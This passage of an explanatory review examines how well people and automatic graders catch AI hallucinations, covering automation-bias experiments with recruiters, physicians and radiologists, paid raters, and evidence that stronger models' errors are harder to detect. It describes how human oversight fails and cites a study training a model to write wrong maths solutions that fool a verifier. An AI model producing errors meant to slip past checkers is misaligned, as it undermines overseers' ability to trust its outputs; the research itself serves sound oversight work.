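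Searching for evidence reduces this risk because the grader no longer relies only on what it remembers. *MARCH* goes further by withholding some information from the grader, since a grader that sees the question, the documents and the answer together tends to confirm the answer.

Graders can agree and still be wrong about what counts as a hallucination. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a grader for teams of AI agents that penalised agents for reporting a teammate's false claim, even when they did not endorse it. Three new graders agreed on about 95% of items when asked what each output asserted. The paper cautions that such agreement "shows reliability, not validity", and that only human labels could establish validity.

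### Work that remains for people

Someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, changing the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0.5 doubled the share of questions the model declined to answer. No automatic check can determine which of the two resulting models is better, because that depends on whether users want help with a quiz or a prescription. Models can draft rubrics, as they did for Wang and colleagues, but people still choose whether coverage should count for 40% of the reward or 10%.

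People also have to check the graders. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each grader's accuracy and find the mistakes that graders share. This needs far less labour than rating every training comparison. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer, but at that price a check of 500 answers would cost $2,000. Without such a check, it remains possible that their model learned to score well on VeriScore as well as to give accurate answers. They trained and tested it with different versions of the tool, which reduces this risk, but both versions use the same basic procedure.

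When developers test an automatic grader against human labels, the quality of the labels matters more than their number. If hurried annotators miss an error that the grader finds, the test counts the grader's correct answer as a false alarm. Adjusting the grader to match the annotators would then teach it to miss the same errors. The people who validate a grader therefore need more time and expertise than the raters it replaces.

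Some disputes will remain even if automatic checks take over. When Cecil and Freedman gave two medical experts the same section, the experts agreed 81% of the time, which is hardly more than chance because both usually said there was an error. Two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. A statement about when a patient should see a doctor can be true according to a published guideline but misleading in a clinician's judgement, so a developer has to choose whose verdict the grader should learn to predict.

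## Do people check less when the system is more reliable?

The case for automatic checks is stronger if people are less attentive when using better systems. A direct test has to vary a system's reliability while keeping the task the same. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, did this in an experiment with professional recruiters. He also built a mathematical model to explain why a better system might lead to worse decisions.

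### Why a better system could mean worse decisions

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, imagines a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate, who is either suitable or unsuitable. An AI system gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and the scores of the two kinds of candidate follow different distributions:

density for suitable candidates = a × s^(a−1)

density for unsuitable candidates = a × (1 − s)^(a−1)

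The number a is the system's precision. At a = 1 both densities are flat, so the score is useless. As a grows, suitable candidates' scores cluster near 1 and unsuitable candidates' scores near 0. If half of all candidates are suitable, Bayes' rule gives

P(suitable, given s) = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one nothing. The recruiter can go by the score or investigate the candidate at a cost C, which always reveals the right answer. Investigating is worthwhile whenever going by the score would leave a chance of error above C. A more precise system produces fewer doubtful scores, so the recruiter investigates less often. With C = 0.1, the model gives these results:

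| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% |

As the AI improves, the joint accuracy of recruiter and AI first falls, then recovers. Raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 85% removes two fifths of its errors, but the recruiter investigates so much less that more errors go uncaught.

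The recruiter in this example has a reason to check less. Accuracy drops by 0.6 points, but the recruiter no longer has to investigate 31% of the candidates, and their payoff after the cost of investigating rises from 0.91 to 0.935. An employer is worse off only if they care about accuracy and not about the recruiter's effort. The drop in accuracy also depends on the cost of investigating, C. If C is 0.3, the same improvement in the AI cuts wrong decisions from 9.0% to 7.1%. Dell'Acqua's theorem is therefore only that a more precise system *can* make decisions worse.

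The least realistic assumption is that investigating always reveals the truth. This is why a recruiter with a useless AI never makes a mistake in the first row of the table. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this problem and says the curve would be J-shaped with imperfect effort. His proof that people who underestimate the AI make more accurate decisions relies on the same assumption. A recruiter whose own investigations are less accurate than the AI would do better to trust it.

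### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters on a freelance platform and paid them an average of $40.25 an hour, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided which candidates to interview based only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were right.

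He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group had no AI. Another had an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, which he called "Bad AI", and a third had one that was right about 85% of the time, which he called "Good AI". The last group had a benchmark that reported the right answer. Recruiters learned from their instructions how accurate their system was.

The recruiters judged four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned AI, if they had one, and learned after each whether they had been right. Only the remaining 32 applications, judged without feedback, counted towards the results. Dell'Acqua also excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions. In the table below, the figure for each group with AI is the no-AI average plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

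| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters clearly deferred more to the better systems. The difference in accuracy is much less certain. Accuracy was only one point higher with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI (p = 0.52), and the data are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for the better AI to a four-point advantage for the worse one. Recruiters with the worse AI also did better on the confidence-weighted measure, by 0.21 points out of 10 (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

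Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the timings do not show that good advice made them less careful than they would have been alone. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. They did not open significantly more of each application, so they probably spent the extra time weighing the recommendation against what they had already read.

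Two other claims about the experiment are not well supported by its tables. The abstract says that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved. Their advantage over the no-AI group was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second, so they improved no faster than people working alone. Dell'Acqua also attributes the effect to experienced recruiters, who gained 3.1 points from the 75% AI while inexperienced ones gained 0.4. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

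The study has nonetheless become influential. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard counts it among its foundational research, although *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2026 paper by Dell'Acqua and others, still cites it as a 2022 working paper.

### How many errors the recruiters caught

Dell'Acqua does not report a detection rate, but his averages imply one. Each time a recruiter overrides a wrong recommendation, the pair gains a correct decision compared with the AI alone, and each time the recruiter overrides a right one, the pair loses one. As shares of all decisions,

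recruiter's accuracy = AI's accuracy + wrong advice overridden − right advice overridden

The two kinds of override must also add up to the share of recommendations that recruiters did not follow, which was 47% with the 75% AI and 26% with the 85% AI. Solving the two equations gives:

| | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 95% | 52% |
| Right recommendations overridden | 31% | 22% |
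| Wrong recommendations followed, per 100 decisions | 1 | 7 |

Taken at face value, these results show that more errors got through with the better AI. The miss rate rose from about 5% to 48%, which far more than cancels the fall in the AI's error rate. Overall accuracy hardly changed because recruiters with the worse AI also rejected more good advice.

But the 95% figure is hard to believe. Recruiters working alone got 28% of decisions wrong, and according to Dell'Acqua's instructions, the AI's mistakes fell on close calls, which should have been harder than average. Recruiters who ignored the 75%-accurate AI would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, if their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes. The reported figure is 53%, so perhaps the measure of following advice isn't simple agreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people defer less to a system they believe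 is worse, but weak evidence about how many more errors they catch.

### Would the AI have done better alone?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. He points out that the better AI was right 85% of the time, while recruiters using it were right about 74% of the time. Recruiters using the worse AI were only as accurate as that AI was alone. In his view, the recruiters were too attentive, and employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

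The benchmark group's results support him. Those recruiters read that their system was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they followed it only 85% of the time and lost about 15 points of accuracy as a result. Collins also quotes a popular account from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with none, but the table shows they did slightly better.

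A general condition determines when review helps. Suppose a system's error rate is p, reviewers correct a share d of its errors, and they spoil a share s of its correct outputs. Review raises accuracy only if

p × d > (1 − p) × s

Recruiters caught 52% of the errors made by the AI that was right 85% of the time. At that detection rate, they would lower overall accuracy if they changed more than about 9% of its right recommendations to wrong ones, and they changed about 22%. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, that limit is only 0.5% of its correct outputs. Better systems thus leave less room for reviewers to substitute their own guesses.

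Checking for hallucinations is often unlike the recruiters' task. The recruiters could not look up a candidate's math score, so extra effort only made their guesses more careful. A lawyer who doubts that a case exists can search for it in a database and will rarely reject a real one by mistake. Dell'Acqua's assumption that effort leads to the right answer fits this kind of checking better than it fits his own experiment. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument is more like the recruiters' task, and Collins's warning applies there.

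Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions for the two systems differed in wording as well as numbers. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the worse one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He suspects that any effect came from this wording, in which case an employer could keep people alert by describing a good system less favorably. He thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to replicate.

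In medical experiments, Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, gave participants the same error percentage, worded either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. The AI influenced participants' decisions less when the wording emphasised the risk.

Most reviewers have to judge a system's reliability from experience, which is difficult when errors are rare. A model that is wrong 2% of the time has a 36% chance of giving 50 correct answers in a row, and one that is wrong 1% of the time has a 61% chance, so a reviewer who has seen 50 correct answers can hardly tell the two apart. Errors that reviewers miss also make the system look more reliable than it is. Dell'Acqua avoided both problems by telling recruiters how accurate the AI was, so the experiment doesn't show how attention would change without that information.

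### Physicians with faulty advice

Researchers can also plant errors in a system's advice to measure how readily people accept false statements. This method cannot show on its own that a better track record makes people accept more of them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of this kind in *Trust or Verify?*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

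*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT.

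These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the whole drop in accuracy came from the three altered cases, physicians shown the flawed advice got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of those. That is roughly 29 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 altered cases than with sound advice, even though the physicians had training meant to prevent this.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 29 may be cases where physicians lacked helpful advice and would have been wrong even without the errors. The trial also does not measure how often physicians noticed errors, because a physician can diagnose a case correctly without noticing the error in the advice, for instance by never reading it. The advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a physician would meet in practice, which could have made participants more suspicious than usual.

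*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* supports the same conclusion. Sound suggestions from a language model improved less experienced physicians' diagnoses of rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' diagnoses. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

### Reliance that builds up with use

An earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

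| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion. They rejected wrong suggestions at least that often, since they may also have rejected some and then chosen another wrong rating. Even so, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with one time in five when it was correct.

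The study does not isolate the effect of the ten correct suggestions at the start, because it had no second group whose system made mistakes from the beginning. Radiologists might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often without that good first impression.

In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Nicolas Spatola (2024) compared a chatbot that gave only instructions for solving a task with one that gave only the answer and one that gave both. In *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* (Tech Policy Press), he writes that people came to rely more on formats built for speed, especially direct answers. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

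This result matters for chatbots, which usually supply the answer directly. It suggests that attention might also fall as models improve because users stop asking for explanations and take the answer alone. But Spatola varied the form of the help, not its reliability. Someone who has received only answers may miss a later error because they trust the system or because they never learned how to do the task. The second explanation is less likely to apply to reviewers who are already experts.

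Such experiments are hard to combine into a single detection rate because they measure different outcomes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier studies that exposed people to AI errors. The outcomes include self-reported reliance, whether people accepted an answer or looked it up, and the share of errors they detected. Someone could report relying heavily on a system and still detect most of its errors.

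### When people trust AI too little

The opposite failure, rejecting good advice, is also well documented. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed strongly by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. If physicians accepted all of a strong model's answers, the first study should have found a clear benefit.

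People may also object to what a system says, regardless of how accurate it has been. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful after seeing an AI's verdict. When a low-accuracy AI called a statement deceptive, their judgments moved about 22 points towards "truthful", but when it called a statement truthful, they moved only about 8 points towards "deceptive". Participants generally departed further from the AI's verdict when it expressed more confidence, so confident language does not always persuade people, at least when it accuses someone of lying.

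People's trust in a system also depends on which errors it makes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at a task described as easy than after it failed at one described as hard. People could therefore trust one model more than another even if both have the same error rate. When a model stops making elementary mistakes, its users may become less suspicious because they no longer see the errors that most made them doubt it.

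Surveys are more reassuring than the experiments. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for instance against other online sources. But someone who checks one reply in fifty could give the same answer, and people may overstate how careful they are.

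There is some evidence that people do not steadily come to rely on AI more as they get used to it. WRKdefined's *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI* describes a study that followed over 1,000 people in the United States for ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI, particularly personal ones, while delegation of professional writing stayed about the same. But this finding concerns whether people delegate a task, and someone who delegates less often might still check the output less each time.

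### Paid raters

None of these experiments tested the raters whose choices train a model. Those raters might check more or less carefully than the recruiters and physicians did. They usually see two answers, which may expose a contradiction, but they may also earn a flat fee with no bonus for accuracy.

In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, annotators missed many errors that experts later found. This study comes closest to the raters' task, but it exaggerates how much the annotators missed because it selected disputed passages. It also did not compare annotators used to a good model with annotators used to a bad one.

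Raters can agree with each other more even as they check less. Suppose one answer in a pair is accurate and the other is false but reads better. If careful raters choose the accurate one 70% of the time, two of them agree on 58% of such pairs. If careless raters judge by style and choose the accurate one only 10% of the time, two of them agree on 82%. A developer who measured only agreement would think the careless raters were better.

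Raters who ask a chatbot to do the comparison would cause the same problem. Two raters using the same chatbot would nearly always agree, and the developer would be paying for human judgment but getting the judgment of an unknown AI.

Speed is not much better as a measure, because a rater who gets faster may be skipping checks or may have had practice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters went through the second half of their applications somewhat faster than the first, and their accuracy did not fall.

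A developer could test raters directly by planting known errors among answers from a weak model and a strong one. To detect a drop from 80% to 60% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 80 planted errors for each model, assuming each miss is independent of the others. If one comparison in a hundred contained a planted error, the test would take about 8,000 comparisons per model, fewer than the 33,000 prompts for which OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to train InstructGPT's reward model. Until developers publish such tests, the claim that raters check less as models improve rests on studies of people doing other work.

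### Invented cases in court

Reviewers with strong reasons to check also let hallucinations through. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A search of a legal database would have shown that the cases didn't exist.

The episode shows that professional review can fail even when the error is easy to verify and the penalty is public. But it is a poor example of complacency, because the lawyer who used ChatGPT had not come to trust it through a long run of good answers. He told the court that he had never used it for legal research before and had not known that its content could be false.

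We can't calculate how often lawyers miss AI-invented cases from the number of court filings that cite them, because nobody counts the drafts in which a lawyer found the invented case and removed it. If courts had identified 1,000 such filings, lawyers might have missed the invented cases in 1% of 100,000 drafts that contained them, or in half of 2,000. The number of filings could also rise while each lawyer checks more carefully, if more lawyers use chatbots.

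Court filings get more scrutiny than most documents, because opposing lawyers gain by finding a false citation. Nobody has the same incentive to look for a false detail in an internal report or a patient's summary, so similar failures there are less likely to be discovered.

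## Are the errors of stronger models harder for people to detect?

A reviewer who checks a new model as carefully as the old one may still catch a smaller share of its errors, because the remaining errors are harder to see. In signal detection terms, complacency and the rarity of errors raise the reviewer's threshold for objecting, while subtler errors reduce d′, the amount by which wrong answers stand out from correct ones. With a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, a reviewer catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct answers. If d′ falls to 1 and the threshold stays the same, the reviewer still flags 16% of correct answers but catches only 50% of errors.

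Errors could become harder to detect because the glaring ones disappear first. Suppose an older model makes 50 glaring errors, of which people catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. If its successor makes only 10 of the same glaring errors and 40 of the same subtle ones, the detection rate falls from 60% to 42%, but people miss 29 errors instead of 40. This kind of improvement only removes errors, so it can't increase the number that people miss.

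The other two possible causes can increase it. A better model may write more fluently, so that readers accept a falsehood they would have questioned in a clumsier answer. People may also ask a better model harder questions, and then lack the knowledge to judge its answers.

### Obvious and elusive hallucinations

Image descriptions are convenient for studying how easily people notice errors, because the checker can see all the evidence. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, gave 40 volunteers pictures with short descriptions and 15 seconds to find the wrong word, if there was one. One picture showed a boat under a cloudy sky. All five people who judged a description of the sky as cloudless spotted the error, but only one in five spotted it when the description said the boat was made of wood. The median response to the wooden boat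 took 2.3 seconds, so several people probably accepted the claim without looking closely, which can happen when an error is plausible and nothing prompts people to check it.

The same group built a larger dataset for *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, with 65 volunteers and a 20-second limit. Five people judged each item. The researchers called a hallucination obvious if at least four judged it correctly. They called it elusive if no more than two did, or if three did but the median response took longer than 12 seconds. The dataset contains 1,114 obvious hallucinations, 715 elusive ones and 899 accurate items.

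Obvious and elusive errors involved similar mixes of objects, attributes, actions and numbers, so a developer can't find the elusive ones just by checking one type of claim, such as claims about colour. For a picture of a boy with a goose, everyone rejected the false claim that there was a toy gun, but only 40% noticed that the "blue candy" in the description was actually the boy's pacifier.

Five judgements give only a rough label for a single error. An error that 60% of people would detect has about a one-in-three chance of being labelled "obvious" (caught by at least four of five volunteers) and almost the same chance of being labelled "elusive" (caught by no more than two). The labels are therefore more useful for comparing large groups of errors than for classifying a particular one.

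### A more accurate model with less visible errors

The researchers then trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used DAPO, a method related to GRPO that skips questions on which the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The reward depended only on whether an answer matched a human-reviewed reference, not on raters' preferences, so training on human approval could not have caused any drop in detection.

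To measure how well people detect errors, the researchers had the original model, the trained model, and a third version (explained below) describe the same images. They picked 100 sentences containing errors from each version's descriptions. Ten participants judged whether each sentence matched its image, without knowing which version had written it.

| Version | Correct on elusive items | Errors people detected | Average time per sentence |
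|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 seconds |
| Trained for correctness | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.2 seconds |
| Trained with a penalty for elusive errors | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.8 seconds |

Training for correctness made the model much better on elusive items, but people caught fewer of its remaining errors. The trained model's reputation couldn't have made participants less careful, and errors were equally common in all three sets. Participants also spent slightly longer on the trained model's errors than on the original model's. This is good evidence that the errors themselves were harder to detect.

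People who relied on the trained model could still be better off. Its error rate on the dataset's test questions fell from 39.3% to 22.7%. If people missed errors in those answers at the rates found in the other test (30% before training and 40% after), they would miss about 9 errors per 100 answers instead of 12. The miss rate would have to rise to 52% to cancel the gain in accuracy. This is only a rough guide, because the two tests used different tasks.

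The ten-point drop is also uncertain. If participants always agreed about a sentence, the test would amount to 100 observations per version, and the drop would be 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If all ten participants judged every sentence and their verdicts were independent, the drop would be nearly five standard errors. The real figure lies between these, and the paper reports no margin of error. The 17-point gap between the two trained versions is more certain, because it would be 2.7 standard errors even if participants always agreed.

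The test also differed from ordinary use in several ways. The prompt told the models to "make bold inferences" about unclear details, which encourages plausible guesses. Only about one sentence in eleven was accurate, so participants who objected to everything would have scored 100%, and the paper does not report how often they rejected the accurate sentences. The researchers could only test people on errors they had already found, so the test may have missed the subtlest ones.

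Participants answered in about 12 seconds and needed only the image. The experiment did not test people checking long factual answers, who may have much more time but have to look elsewhere for evidence.

### Penalising the errors that people miss

The third version in the table came from a method that the researchers call DAPO-V. It penalises a wrong answer more heavily when people are poor at checking the question. If a is the share of people who judged the item correctly, its weight is 1 − a. The model's risk is then

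risk = average of (1 − a) × (chance that the model answers wrongly)

The average covers only questions with human judgements. Training aims for as many correct answers as possible while keeping the risk within a budget, δ. A budget of 0.1 worked best in the researchers' validation tests.

A multiplier λ turns this limit into a reward. If h is the share of training questions that have human judgements, then

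reward for a correct answer = 1

reward for a wrong answer = −(λ/h)(1 − a)

Like GRPO, the method compares each answer with the others the model gave to the same question. Write C = 1 for a correct answer and C = 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average reward gives

advantage = (1 + (λ/h)(1 − a)) × (C − group's average C)

At the start of training, λ/h = 0.5, so a question that everyone judged correctly has a factor of 1 and one that only a fifth of people judged correctly has a factor of 1.4. If two of eight answers are right, a right answer has an advantage of 0.75 on the first question and 1.05 on the second. A wrong answer has −0.25 and −0.35. GRPO normally divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but the researchers leave out that step because it would cancel the extra weight.

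The multiplier adjusts itself after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (measured risk − δ)

The method keeps λ between 0 and 1. If the risk is above budget, λ rises and training penalizes elusive errors more. If the risk is below budget, λ falls and training focuses more on general correctness. To avoid overreacting to one batch, the researchers use a weighted average of the previous risk estimate (four fifths) and the new one (one fifth). They measure the risk before DAPO discards any questions, since otherwise they would leave out those that the model always gets wrong.

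Across three models, the method raised accuracy on elusive items by 5.8 to 9.7 points compared with training for correctness alone. A constant penalty produced much of this gain. On the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 55.9% with no penalty, 63.8% with a constant penalty and 65.1% with the adaptive version. The adaptive version's advantage over a constant penalty was larger on the other two models, about 3.5 and 4 points, but the constant penalty gave them slightly higher overall accuracy.

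The weight depends on the question, so an obvious wrong answer and a subtle one to the same question receive the same penalty. The method therefore trains the model to be right on questions where people are poor at spotting errors, but doesn't directly reward it for making its remaining errors easy to notice. It also requires several human judgements for every weighted question, from people like those who will eventually check the model.

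### Do the easy errors disappear first?

In this experiment, training for correctness removed 49% to 58% of the three models' errors on obvious items, but only 23% to 36% of their errors on elusive ones.

These figures imply that elusive errors grew from 48% to 59% of the 8-billion-parameter model's errors on the hallucinated items, assuming the dataset's overall mix. If people caught 90% of obvious errors and 30% of elusive ones, detection would drop from 61% to 55%. The disappearance of obvious errors could therefore account for much of the fall the researchers measured.

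It can't explain why people detected 77% of the errors from the version with the penalty. Obvious errors also fell faster than elusive ones in that version, so elusive errors made up 55% of the total. The same calculation predicts a detection rate of 57%, between the rates for the other two versions, but the measured rate was higher than both. Perhaps the penalty changed how the model describes images, or perhaps the 100 sentences happened to contain errors that were easy to detect.

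*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) compared many more models, but tested automatic detectors instead of people. Annotators marked errors in captions from several models, and other models then scored each sentence for accuracy. The paper measures detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random correct sentence a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Rarer errors alone do not lower AUROC.

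| Model that wrote the captions | Wrong sentences | AUROC, GPT-5-mini as detector | AUROC, Gemini 3 Pro as detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 73.0% | 83.0% |
| CogVLM | 8.5% | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 64.1% | 75.8% |

The strongest models made the fewest errors, and those errors were the hardest for detectors to identify. GPT-5-mini did hardly better than chance at detecting errors in Gemini 3 Pro's captions. The error rates come from the benchmark's table of counts. A passage in the paper gives 6.5% for Gemini 3 instead, but the strongest models still made the fewest errors by that figure.

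Saito and colleagues found that caption errors were harder to detect when the model that wrote the caption scored higher on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images. They suggest that stronger models understand most scenes, so only subtle mistakes remain. A low error rate alone does not make errors hard to find. CogVLM made errors about as often as GPT-4o, but its errors were as easy to detect as ShareGPT's.

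People might find these errors more easily than the detectors did. The detectors were especially weak at noticing wrong counts and directions, which a person can often check by looking again. They also favoured their own captions, and related models may share blind spots that people don't have. Human annotators and the researchers eventually agreed on every error in the benchmark, so people can find them with enough care. The benchmark does not show how many a single reader would miss.

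Some evidence suggests that as text models improve, errors on easy questions are not the first to disappear. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. It rated each question by how hard people expected it to be. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, accuracy improved mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Models that could add very long numbers sometimes failed at sums such as 3913 + 92.

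People may miss errors even on questions they find easy, since someone who could easily do a sum may still accept a wrong total without working it out. The study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, which might make fewer simple mistakes. Even so, it shows that models can improve without first improving on the questions people find easiest.

### Fluent and confident wording

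The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) says that early language models often produced nonsense, while modern models' fluency makes their hallucinations harder to detect, but it does not measure the difference. *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* similarly warns mathematicians that compelling language can keep them from recognising errors.

A result from HalDec-Bench suggests how this might happen. Saito and colleagues used Llama 4 to calculate how probable each caption sentence was as text, pairing it with a random image so the picture would have little influence. Wrong sentences tended to be more probable than correct ones. Many hallucinations may therefore describe what a reader would expect, such as a wooden boat, when the truth is more unusual.

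*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers can judge an answer from its wording. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance the answer was correct. The study also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence (AUC) | Readers' confidence (AUC) |
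|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

AUC is AUROC expressed on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is chance. Readers gave a correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only about 59% of the time. In the earlier formula for raters choosing between two answers, a 59% success rate corresponds to an 18% detection rate. The models' internal confidence was a considerably better guide to which answers were wrong, but their explanations did not convey it.

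A second experiment varied the wording and length. Readers had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" and more in longer explanations. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose expressed certainty matched the model's confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether an answer hides uncertainty therefore depends partly on its style, which a developer can change without making the model more knowledgeable.

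These results do not show that better models are more misleading. Readers did about equally badly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, although the questions differed and the researchers deliberately included many that each model was unsure about. All three models are also old now.

Training can make answers harder to check without making them more fluent. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions looked very different from those people write, and people with limited time found them hard to evaluate. The maths was simple, so a lack of specialist knowledge is unlikely to explain this difficulty.

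Kirchner and colleagues also trained the model to play two roles, writing correct solutions that a smaller model would accept and writing wrong solutions that would fool it. As training went on, people became better at judging the correct solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. Errors that are harder for a small model to detect can therefore be harder for people too, which is some reason to expect HalDec-Bench's pattern to extend to human readers.

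The model trained to write checkable solutions was less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. To avoid this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a separate model to rewrite finished solutions to make them easier to check. The rewriting did not reduce accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with human checkers to future work.

### Questions beyond the checker's knowledge

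Readers may have no way to spot an error if they don't know the subject and can't look it up. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's. With GPT-3.5 they were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model alone. With PaLM 2 the figures were 45% and 47%. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Clearer wording from the model could have helped them recognize doubtful answers, but they still wouldn't have known which answer was correct.

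Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked people to mark model outputs as correct or incorrect. People could recognise hard questions, on which the models made more errors, but they did not reject enough answers to compensate. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Errors on hard questions can still be detectable. An anagram, for example, may be hard to solve but is easy to check, because the reader can compare the letters.

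Most participants were not experts, so the results apply better to ordinary users than to professional reviewers. The published breakdown compares detection across levels of difficulty, not generations of models. It therefore supports the prediction that detection will fall if people use better models for harder questions, but does not show that a newer model's errors are harder to spot on the same questions.

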